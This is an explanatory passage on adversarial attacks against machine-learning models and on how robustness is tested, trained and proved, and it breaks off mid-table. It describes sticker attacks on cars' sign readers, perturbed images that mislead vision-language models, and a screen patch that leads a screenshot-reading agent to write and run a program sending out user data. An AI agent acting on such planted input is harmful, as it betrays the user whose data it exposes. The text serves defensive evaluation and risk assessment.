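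Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs, with one car able to read both. Testing these five pairs of car and sign with three attacks and two substitute detectors gave 30 combinations. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised every clean sign. The stickers never hid the sign in 28 of the combinations, and in the other two they hid the stop sign from the same car on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models.

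The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, hid the stop sign in all three runs. A low success rate on research models is therefore weak evidence that a particular product is safe.

Wang and colleagues think that memory may explain much of the gap. They showed the cars a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. If a car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign and remembers any detection, and an attack works with probability $f$ on each chance, then

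$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = f^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-f)^m .$$

With $f = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, an attack succeeds 3% of the time at hiding a real sign and 97% of the time at planting a false one. The formulas treat the chances as independent, but successive views of the same sticker are not. When Wang and colleagues applied this correction to white-box attacks on research models, the success rate for hiding signs with Eykholt and colleagues' method fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. Another of the three methods had a corrected rate of 45.1% for hiding signs and 87.6% for planting them. The researchers did not try to plant signs in front of the cars, so the 6.67% figure covers only the harder goal, hiding them.

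But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that the stickers fooled did remember signs. The researchers could not inspect the software to find out more.

The slow driving may also have protected the cars. If a sign is visible from 30 metres and a car needs one second to memorise it, the car has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph and just over two at 30 mph. By the formula, an attack that works 80% of the time on each chance would hide the sign from the slow car 5% of the time and from the faster car 61% of the time.

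Three runs per combination is also a small sample. Taken alone, no successes in three runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gave the car many chances to detect the sign and that the outcome never varied between runs. Their argument is reasonable for sunny afternoons on that roof, where they ran the tests, but weaker for rain or dusk. They also estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023, but this counts every such car sold by five brands, and they tested only four models.

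### Images given to chatbots and agents

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Attacks on commercial models usually rely on transfer, which means that the attacker alters an image to fool open models and then gives it to the commercial one. The attack succeeds if the commercial model's description of the altered image matches a different image that the attacker chose.

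*SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports results with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 for three commercial models, all since superseded. The attack fooled GPT-4o with 97% of the images and made it output the attacker's chosen content with 79%. The rates were 89% and 67% for Gemini 2.0, and 67% and 26% for Claude 3.5.

Newer models seem to resist a given attack better than older ones. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports that M-Attack, an earlier attack, had a targeted success rate of 66% on GPT-4.1 and 34% on GPT-5-mini, and 53% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% on Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than GPT-4.1, so age may not explain all of the difference between those two. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 ones.

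But attacks are improving too. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover up parts of a picture, watch how a model's description changes, and concentrate the perturbation on the parts that matter most. They report success rates of up to 97% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best rate was still 93% when they did the probing on an open model and sent nothing to the target until the final test. The signal-to-noise ratio, their measure of visibility, stayed above 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of at most about 8 brightness levels out of 255. These success rates are the best results, not averages, so an attacker should expect lower ones.

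Attack success also varies widely between models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded about 2% of the time on one small open model, Phi-3.5-Vision, and more than 45% on another, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, at the larger budgets.

A wrong description does damage only when someone or something acts on it. Some agents take screenshots of a user's computer, decide what to do next, and issue mouse clicks and keystrokes. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, perturbed a patch of the screen, such as a wallpaper or a picture in a social media post, so that an agent that captured it would write out a harmful program and run it. The program could send the user's private data to the attacker.

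The researchers worked within several limits. The attacker controls only the patch, the agent's software resizes the screenshot, and another program first labels the buttons and text on the screen. The perturbation must leave those labels unchanged. They report that their patches still worked with user requests and screen layouts they had not optimised them for, and even when the agent came across one during another task.

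Aichberger and colleagues needed the model's parameters. An attacker could get these for an agent built on a model with public weights, but a patch for a closed model would have to transfer from another model. Transfer is probably harder here than in the description experiments, because the agent has to produce several lines of exact commands, whereas many different sentences would count as describing the wrong picture.

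### Do real attackers use them?

Researchers carried out all of these attacks to see whether they would work. In an incident, by contrast, the attacker wants the result and somebody is relying on the system. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or used gradients. They presented that result in February 2023, so it doesn't cover the years since.

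Researchers who studied a phishing detector in use argue that attackers have easier options. A cybersecurity company gave them data from the detector, which in July 2022 alone could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion tricks known for decades. These tricks came from real attacks and required no knowledge of the model's weights.

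An attacker also has to get past defenses other than the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on sending many queries, and the system doesn't return its decisions immediately. An attacker trying to estimate a gradient from those decisions would receive only a few of them, after a delay.

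The other part of the argument is how much effort and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers count queries, which would miss the hours the winners spent thinking. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

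*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to network intrusion detection, where outsiders can't see the weights or easily query the system. It concludes that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits in this setting.

The lack of reported incidents is limited evidence that attacks are rare. The phishing sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would miss a page that an attacker had optimised until the detector was confidently wrong. Incident databases can also miss successful attacks, because a successful perturbation looks like an ordinary mistake, and the victim may never find out or may prefer not to publish. If ten attacks had succeeded and each had a 2% chance of being recognised and reported, there would be about an 82% chance that even a complete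 collection of public reports contained none of them.

An attacker can also perturb inputs without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. If attackers choose the easiest method, their choice will change as defenders block the easy routes or as published code makes the harder ones easier. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say at the end of their presentation that they can't yet prove their claim.

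Their evidence is good on mass crime such as phishing, where an attacker has thousands of targets and no reason to spend a week on one, but much weaker on a well-funded attacker with a single valuable target.

### From attack evidence to a risk estimate

A risk assessor has to use this evidence to estimate the likelihood and severity of an attack. An experiment's success rate gives the chance that an attack works if someone tries it under the same conditions. The assessor must also ask who would gain from an attack, what access they would need, how many attempts they would get, and what else might stop them.

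| Attack | Who gains | Access needed | Attempts | What else may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a stop sign from a car | Few people, rarely for money | The sign and a substitute model | Few, in public | The driver |
| Get a phishing page past a detector | Fraudsters | A website | Many, at little cost | Other filters, reviewers, a wary victim |
| Take over a screen-reading agent | Data thieves | The model's weights and somewhere to post an image | Unlimited on a private copy | A rule that the user must approve risky actions |
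| Pass cracked vials | The glass supplier | The glass | One per delivery | A leak test |

Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, offer a way to combine the answers. They define risk as the average loss over the inputs and perturbations that a model will meet, weighted by how likely each is. In practice, the assessor splits the setting into scenarios, tests the model in each, and adds up the results:

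$$\hat\rho = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat\rho_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1 .$$

Here $\hat\rho_i$ is the average loss in scenario $i$, which they call a key risk indicator, and $\alpha_i$ is the scenario's weight. Their example is a self-driving car in a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance of a transfer attack on a street sign. A worst-case robustness test in effect sets the attack's probability to one. This helps measure severity, but it would rank a devastating attack that nobody can carry out above moderate harm that happens every week.

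Keeping the scenarios separate lets the assessor see which one contributes most and change a weight without running the model again.

Schwerdtner and colleagues tried the method on 20 image classifiers, with changes in brightness, random noise, rain, fog and three gradient-based attacks. They counted every change of label as the same loss and took a plain average of the indicators. The trial therefore shows how to do the calculation but doesn't supply the hardest inputs, meaningful loss functions and data distributions, which they say remain to be created. Unlike fog, attacks may become more frequent when a model handles them badly, because an attacker who learns of the weakness has more reason to try. The attacker will also pick the street sign where an error does the most harm, so an average over all signs understates the loss.

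The vial line shows how the answers affect an estimate (all numbers are invented). Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that the glass supplier tries to pass off cracked stock, and a 10% chance that a pattern designed on a substitute model fools the camera. If it does, 2,000 cracked vials get past the camera before anyone notices. A leak test further down the line catches 95% of them, so 100 reach patients. The expected number reaching patients is 0.02 × 0.10 × 100, or 0.2 vials a year.

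For comparison, if 1,000 cracked vials arrive in a normal year and the model misses 2% of them through ordinary error, 20 go on to the leak test and one reaches a patient. On average, then, ordinary error does five times as much harm as the attack. But the attack would put 100 cracked vials into circulation at once, so the company may reasonably fear it more than the average suggests.

The number of attempts can reverse the ranking. If the supplier can try ten different patterns, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 65%, and the expected harm rises to 1.3 vials a year. The patterns have to be different because in Wang and colleagues' tests each combination worked on all three runs or on none, which suggests that repeating a failed attack may gain nothing. If staff examine the rejected vials and each failed delivery has a 20% chance of exposing the supplier,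 the chance of success drops to 34% and the expected harm to 0.7 vials a year, with no change to the model.

The leak test helps even more because it doesn't use the camera, so no pattern on the glass can fool it. If the company replaced the leak test with a second camera whose model missed half of the patterned vials, 1,000 of those vials would reach patients instead of 100. Two similar models can share a weakness, so the assessor shouldn't multiply their error rates as if they were independent.

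The least certain number is the 2% chance that the supplier tries at all. If the supplier makes ten attempts and staff examine the rejects, the attack and ordinary error do equal harm on average when that chance is about 3%. The company can't find out by testing the model whether the true figure is 1% or 5%. The purchasing department might be able to estimate it better, because it knows the supplier's finances and record on returned stock.

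## How is resistance to perturbation tested?

Ideally, a tester would report the share of inputs that a model still gets right whatever an attacker does within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that computing this share exactly is generally intractable, and that the problem is NP-hard (roughly, no known method is fast in every case) even for a network with a single layer. Testers therefore run an attack and count the inputs that survive it. If $A(x)$ is the altered input that the attack produces within the budget, then

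$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for all}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon\big]\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i))=y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The right side is the robust accuracy that a test measures. If an attack leaves the vial model correct on 700 of 1,000 photographs, the left side is at most 70%. It could be 69% or 5%, depending on what a better attack would do. (Formal proofs work from the other direction and give a lower bound.) A weak attack and a strong model can produce the same high score, and much of the work in testing goes into telling them apart.

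### Running a test

Suppose the vial company wants to know whether version 3.2 would resist an attack by its glass supplier. It first defines the threat model, in which the supplier wants cracked vials accepted and can print a faint pattern on the glass. The supplier probably doesn't have the model's weights, but the company can run white-box attacks anyway to cover the worst case. Altering image files is an easy way to begin, but the company should also print the most successful patterns on glass and photograph the results.

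The company should fix the budget before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick the largest budget that its model withstood. Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory point out in *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* that robustness testing implies a robustness requirement set in advance. A budget that lets the attacker paint out the crack is too large, because the altered photograph would look like one of a sound vial and accepting it would not show a fault in the model. Croce and colleagues use budgets at which the correct label should stay the same.

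The attacks should differ in method, because a model can resist one kind but not another. The testers might use a gradient attack that takes many steps from several starting points, and a second attack that uses only the model's scores. They run both on held-out photographs, which the engineers did not use to train the model or tune its defences.

The same test can produce two similar figures, attack success rate and robust accuracy. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 20 of 1,000 cracked vials before any attack, and the attack then flips 98 of the remaining 980. The attack success rate is 10%, but robust accuracy is 88.2% rather than 90%, because it also counts the 20 original errors as failures. A report that gives one figure without defining it can mislead readers by 1.8 points here, and by much more if the model has poor ordinary accuracy.

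If the model has a defence, such as a filter that cleans up each photograph, the testers study how it works and adapt their attacks to it before reporting any results. They report robust accuracy for each attack alone and for all attacks together, with the number of inputs and a confidence interval. The report should also state the threat model, the perturbation budget, the attack settings and the exact version tested, since a change to the model may require a new test.

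### What other tests can show

A natural-noise test exposes a model to disturbances that nobody designed to do harm. Kratkiewicz and colleagues separate targeted stress tests, which use disturbances likely in a particular deployment, from broad ones, which use general disturbances such as noise and missing data. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, recommend disturbances that are meaningful in the system's setting. For a self-driving car, they write, robustness to weather matters more than robustness to image contrast. On the vial line, the company could test with a yellowed lamp and dust on the lens. The result estimates how often the model would fail under such conditions, which the company needs to know to judge everyday reliability. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, mention a serious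 failure that can happen without an attacker, in which a vehicle misses a pedestrian because of image noise.

A network that resists attacks may still do badly on noise. Croce and colleagues give an example on RobustBench's software page, using photographs with heavy simulated fog. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained to resist attacks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Such training does help on average across many kinds of disturbance, but not with every kind, so the company would have to test the ones it expects.

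Metamorphic tests check a relation between outputs when nobody knows the correct answer. For example, rotating a photograph of a vial by one degree shouldn't change the model's decision to accept or reject the vial. The company could check this on 50,000 unlabelled photographs from last week's production without taking up inspectors' time. But a model that accepts every vial would pass perfectly, so a metamorphic test can reveal inconsistency but not establish accuracy.

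Worst-case attacks search for the most harmful change within a set limit. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, even if ordinary noise would never expose it. If an attack fails, how much that shows about the model's resistance depends on how strong the attack was.

In human red-teaming, people play the attacker and may look for failures beyond any fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. They might notice that the camera can't see a crack on the far side of the vial, so an attacker wouldn't need a pattern to hide it. The company learns about a concrete failure it can fix, but it doesn't get a failure rate, because the number of problems found depends on who looked and for how long. A team might find nothing in two days because it lacked the right skills.

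### Gradient masking

Some defences stop an attack by hiding the gradient without fixing the weakness. This is called gradient masking, and the simplest way to cause it is to make a model's scores very large. Suppose a model scores a photograph of a cracked vial 2.0 for reject and 0.5 for accept, and every score is then multiplied by 100. The model still makes the same decision on every possible photograph, so it is as vulnerable as before. But the probability of accept is now about $10^{-65}$, which a computer rounds to zero at ordinary precision. The gradient of the usual training loss is then zero for every pixel, so a gradient attack leaves the photograph unchanged.

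Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that a gradient attack on the usual loss can make a model look much more robust than it is. Under this attack, one published model had a robust accuracy of 79.67% on CIFAR-10, barely below its 81.30% on unaltered images, but other attacks brought it down to 40.22%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made the gradient attack's estimate much more accurate. The researchers who proposed the model had reported 43.17%, close to the lower figure. Another model had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the same kind of attack and 0.00% under a different one.

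A defence can also mask the gradient by rounding. If a filter rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can still run the real filter to get the model's answer, but compute the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. If a defence adds random noise to each input, the gradient changes from run to run, so the attacker averages it over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step. For one randomised defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.8%, they measured 26.3%.

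Croce and colleagues trace both techniques to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who used them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) to break published defences that relied on masking. Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. According to Croce and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found that many defences still failed against new adaptive attacks, even though their inventors had tried to test them adaptively. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that most of the published language model defences it examined also failed against attackers who adapted to them.

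It's hard to know whether researchers tried hard enough to break their own defenses, but there are warning signs. If an attack that sees only the model's scores does better than one that also has the weights, something is probably wrong with the gradients. Attacks built on a substitute model are also useful. As *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) explains, the attacker takes the gradient from the substitute, so the target's gradient masking no longer matters.

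A tester can also raise the budget until it allows any image. The attacker could then replace a photograph of a cracked vial with one of an intact vial, so robust accuracy on cracked vials should fall to zero. If measured accuracy is still 60%, the attack is faulty.

### How AutoAttack combines attacks

Croce and Hein blame many bad evaluations on poorly tuned attacks and on using only one kind of attack. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so testers have nothing to tune.

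Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget, stop at set checkpoints, and halve the step if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. After halving, they resume from the best point so far. One version uses the usual training loss. The other uses a loss built to resist the masking just described, the difference of logits ratio, which in its basic form is

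$$\frac{b-s}{h_1-h_3},$$

where $s$ is the raw score for the correct label, $b$ is the best score among the wrong labels, and $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct label scores 8 and the next two score 5 and 2, the loss is $-3/6$, or $-0.5$. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at $-0.5$, and so the slope doesn't vanish. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries the nine wrong labels that score highest on the original image.

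A third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, and an image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. Combining attacks helps because attacks with similar scores can succeed on different images. For one model in the study, the two strongest attacks gave robust accuracies of 31.19% and 33.61% when run separately, and the full set gave 29.35%.

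Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. For the exception, it was 0.03 points higher, and the original test had used 180 restarts. These results are strong evidence that researchers had been overrating defences, including their own.

The evidence that AutoAttack finds nearly all adversarial examples is limited. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a different attack, BETA, gave almost identical results on leading models. This supports AutoAttack's results, but BETA also follows gradients and could miss the same examples. Croce and colleagues found a model whose robust accuracy AutoAttack overestimated at 18.50%. Restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of once cut the estimate to 7.40%. AutoAttack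 now warns the user if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

The vial company couldn't use AutoAttack exactly as published, because its model has two labels and the ratio above needs a third score. The testers could instead follow the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores, but that would be their own attack, and they should report it as such.

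### What RobustBench ranks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy at fixed perturbation budgets, with separate rankings for natural disturbances such as fog. Its organisers run AutoAttack on each model and also list any lower score from another attack. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random behaviour, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack measures these reliably. A defence's absence from the ranking therefore doesn't show whether it is good or bad.

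The table gives the best scores in RobustBench's model collection as of May 2026. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but with 100 labels, and ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 labels. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. For comparison, the last column gives the highest clean accuracy that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for any model trained in the ordinary way.

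| Data and budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the leading model still misclassifies about one in four images after a change that most people would hardly see. Its score improves on the 66.56% of the leading entry from March 2021. The collection has no models from after 2024.

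The loss in clean accuracy depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. It is about one point against RobustBench's own ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, and nearly six against the best ordinary model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training for robustness, because the networks also differ in design. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary ones of the same design, the average loss on CIFAR-10 was about 8 points under $\ell_\infty$ and 4 under $\ell_2$. These averages include many older models that are worse than the leaders.

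A model's robustness ranking can depend on which attacks are used to score it. Bunzel lists MeanSparse as the most robust model on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, but it ranks second in RobustBench's collection, at 73.10%. The difference may arise because RobustBench's leaderboard has one column for a model's score under AutoAttack and another for its lowest score under any attack.

None of these scores applies to the vial line, because the images, labels and attacker's capabilities are different there. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment, because the perturbations they test may not represent every realistic threat. The leaderboard is more useful to the company as a guide to which training methods have survived independent testing.

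### What a failed attack proves

Suppose an attack fails on all 500 photographs in a test. If its true success rate on photographs of this kind is $p$, the chance of 500 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{500}$. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.6\% .$$

When every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of inputs. (The 63% bound for three failed runs against a car came from the exact formula, since this approximation is poor for so few runs.) A single success among the 500 inputs would raise the bound to about 0.95%. To lower it to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

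The 0.6% bound covers only the attack that the company ran. If the model's scores are 100 times too large, a gradient attack on the usual loss can return every photograph unchanged and fail all 500 times. The bound is then correct for that attack, but a better one might succeed every time. Testing more photographs would lower the bound, but it would still cover only the attack that was run.

The bound also applies only to the kind of photograph in the sample, and it assumes that the photographs are independent. Ten pictures each of 50 vials make 500 photographs, but if all ten pictures of a vial tend to resist or fail together, the company has in effect tested only 50 cases, for which the bound is 5.8%.

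Leaderboard scores also have a margin of error. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a robust accuracy of 73.71% has a 95% margin of about 0.9 points either way from sampling alone. RobustBench evaluates ImageNet models on 5,000 images, and the top two are 0.12 points apart, or six images, which is too small a difference to be a good basis for choosing between them.

To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100. The smaller sample doubles the margin of error, which a confidence interval will show, but the interval won't show whether using fewer steps has weakened the attack and raised the score.

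Some papers report the spread in results over several training runs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, averages AutoAttack results over three random seeds and gives one method a score of 46.95%, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points. This spread helps someone choose a training method, but the vial company runs one particular set of weights and needs the margin for those weights.

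### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success even when each one is unlikely to work, as with the glass supplier's ten patterns. If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, the highest rate that the 500-photograph test does not rule out, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.994^{100}$, or about 45%. A bound that seems low enough for a single delivery may therefore be too high for a service that anyone can query repeatedly.

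Attempts often aren't independent. Suppose one vial in ten is vulnerable, each attempt on a vulnerable vial has a 10% chance of success, and attempts on the others never work. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen vial has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because nine vials in ten aren't vulnerable. If the attacker spreads the 100 attempts over 100 vials, the chance is 63%. A tester who measured only the average rate could not tell these two situations apart.

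An attacker who sees the model's scores can learn from each failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. Square Attack works this way, and AutoAttack's results count its 5,000 queries as one attempt. A report should therefore define what counts as an attempt, since a limit of 5,000 queries a day might allow 5,000 attempts or only one.

On the model where AutoAttack went wrong, extra restarts of Square Attack broke about 60% of the images that had survived. That total alone doesn't show whether further restarts would break more. Every image may have had a 3% chance of breaking on each restart, in which case further restarts would break most of the rest. Alternatively, some images may have broken on the first extra restart, while the others will never break. Testers can distinguish these cases by reporting robust accuracy after one, five and ten restarts, and so on. If accuracy is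 still falling when the test ends, the final figure is too high.

### Tools and standards

Most testers don't need to write these attacks from scratch. Kratkiewicz and colleagues argue for a shared toolbox of common attacks instead of individual, ad hoc ones. They list AutoAttack, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Armory as existing efforts, and connect the last two with GARD, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences, and Armory runs evaluations with it.

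Their references to these tools date from 2021, so anyone choosing one today should check that its developers still maintain it and it works with the software around the model. A tool that can't pass gradients through the company's image filter will produce the false reassurance described above. The test report should name the tool's version for the same reason it names the model's.

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on the robustness of neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. Technical reports set no requirements, so a company that cites Part 1 still has to choose its own perturbation budget, attacks and pass mark. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, and ISO and IEC have also worked on a third part about statistical methods.

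## Can resistance be trained in or proved?

In adversarial training, engineers attack a model during training and teach it the correct answers to the altered inputs. This often makes the model more resistant, but it doesn't prove that the model will resist every attack. Other researchers look for mathematical guarantees that no perturbation within a set limit can change the output.

### Training against an attacker

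Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst versions of those inputs that the budget allows. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) writes the problem as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

The engineer looks for weights that minimize the loss (the outer minimum) when an attacker alters the photographs to maximize it (the inner maximum). For each batch of photographs, the computer runs an attack such as projected gradient descent, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs. It then attacks the updated weights using the next batch.

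An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.03 could lower the score of the linear classifier with 1,000 weights of ±0.1 from +2 to −1, so adversarial training calculates the loss from −1. Under the usual loss for two labels, this raises the loss on this example from 0.13 to 1.31, which strongly pushes training to change the weights. If the classifier could get the same +2 from 20 reliable inputs with weights of 0.5, its absolute weights would add up to 10 instead of 100, and the same attacker could lower the score by only 0.3 instead of 3.

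The main drawback of adversarial training is the computing time. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so using ten steps per batch makes training take roughly eleven times as long. A single-step attack would only about double the ordinary time, but *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks* reports that models trained this way did not resist projected gradient descent.

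The engineer also has to choose the budget in advance. According to *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), $\epsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training and larger values make the model stable over larger distances. A model trained for one budget and distance may have little protection against anything else. Such defences often generalise poorly to unseen attacks, according to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025).

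The method itself also has a gap, because the inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so training uses whatever perturbation the attack finds. If the attack misses the worst one, the model never learns to resist it. The company would still have to put the finished model through the attack tests described earlier.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Models trained to resist attacks usually do worse on ordinary inputs. In Bunzel's comparison of networks of the same design, those trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were on average about 8 percentage points less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

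Fragile features offer one explanation. If a faint furnace texture helps to predict cracks, a model that ignores it will be harder to fool but will also miss some cracks that the texture would have revealed. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), prove that this can force a trade-off. In their invented data, one sturdy feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, and many weak features each agree with it slightly. A model that averages the weak features can be almost perfect, but a small perturbation can reverse all of them at once. Any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ then has a robust accuracy of at most

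$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

That proof covers one kind of data, and Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image collections are different. They measured the distances between images with different labels in several standard collections and found that they were well above the usual limits on perturbation size. A function that is both accurate and robust must therefore exist for those images, and the researchers attribute the observed loss of accuracy to training methods. This fits a theorem in the survey by Bastounis and colleagues that achieving both accuracy and robustness requires a larger network.

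A function can exist and still be very hard to learn from a limited number of photographs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which describes networks built to be provably robust, provides some evidence that more data and larger models help. The researchers trained the same design on CIFAR-10 with and without extra images from a generative model. The extra images raised its ordinary accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%, and the share of test images that it provably classified correctly at an $\ell_2$ budget of 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. On a 400-label part of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%, and the provably correct share at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

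So the trade-off is real for the models people can train today, but its size isn't fixed, at least for images. The vial company should expect to lose some ordinary accuracy and can only find out how much by training the model. It may decide the loss is too high. If adversarial training doubled the 2% of cracked vials that the camera misses in normal operation, the extra harm could easily exceed the expected harm from the glass supplier.

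### Intervals instead of attacks

A proof has to cover every input within the budget, and there are far too many to try. Interval bound propagation handles them all together by replacing each number in the network with a range. Take a network with a single input $x$:

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(2x-1) - 0.28 .$$

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a positive $y$ means accept, the original input is 0.5, and the budget is 0.1, so $x$ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Trying 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 gives 0.12, 0.22 and 0.12. All three are positive, but three tests can't rule out a negative $y$ for some $x$ in between.

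With intervals, the first term lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The quantity $2x-1$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the second term lies between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on $y$ combines the smallest first term with the largest second term, which gives 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.28 = −0.08. The upper bound is 0.6 − 0 − 0.28 = 0.32. This range includes both signs, so it doesn't show whether the network always accepts.

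The range is correct but too wide. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) calls this kind of approximation sound if it contains every value that can occur, even if it also contains others. Here, −0.08 would require $x$ to be 0.4 in the first term and 0.6 in the second at the same time. Interval arithmetic allows this because it doesn't track that both terms depend on the same $x$.

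Splitting the input range at 0.5 fixes the problem:

| Range of $x$ | First term | Second term | Range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
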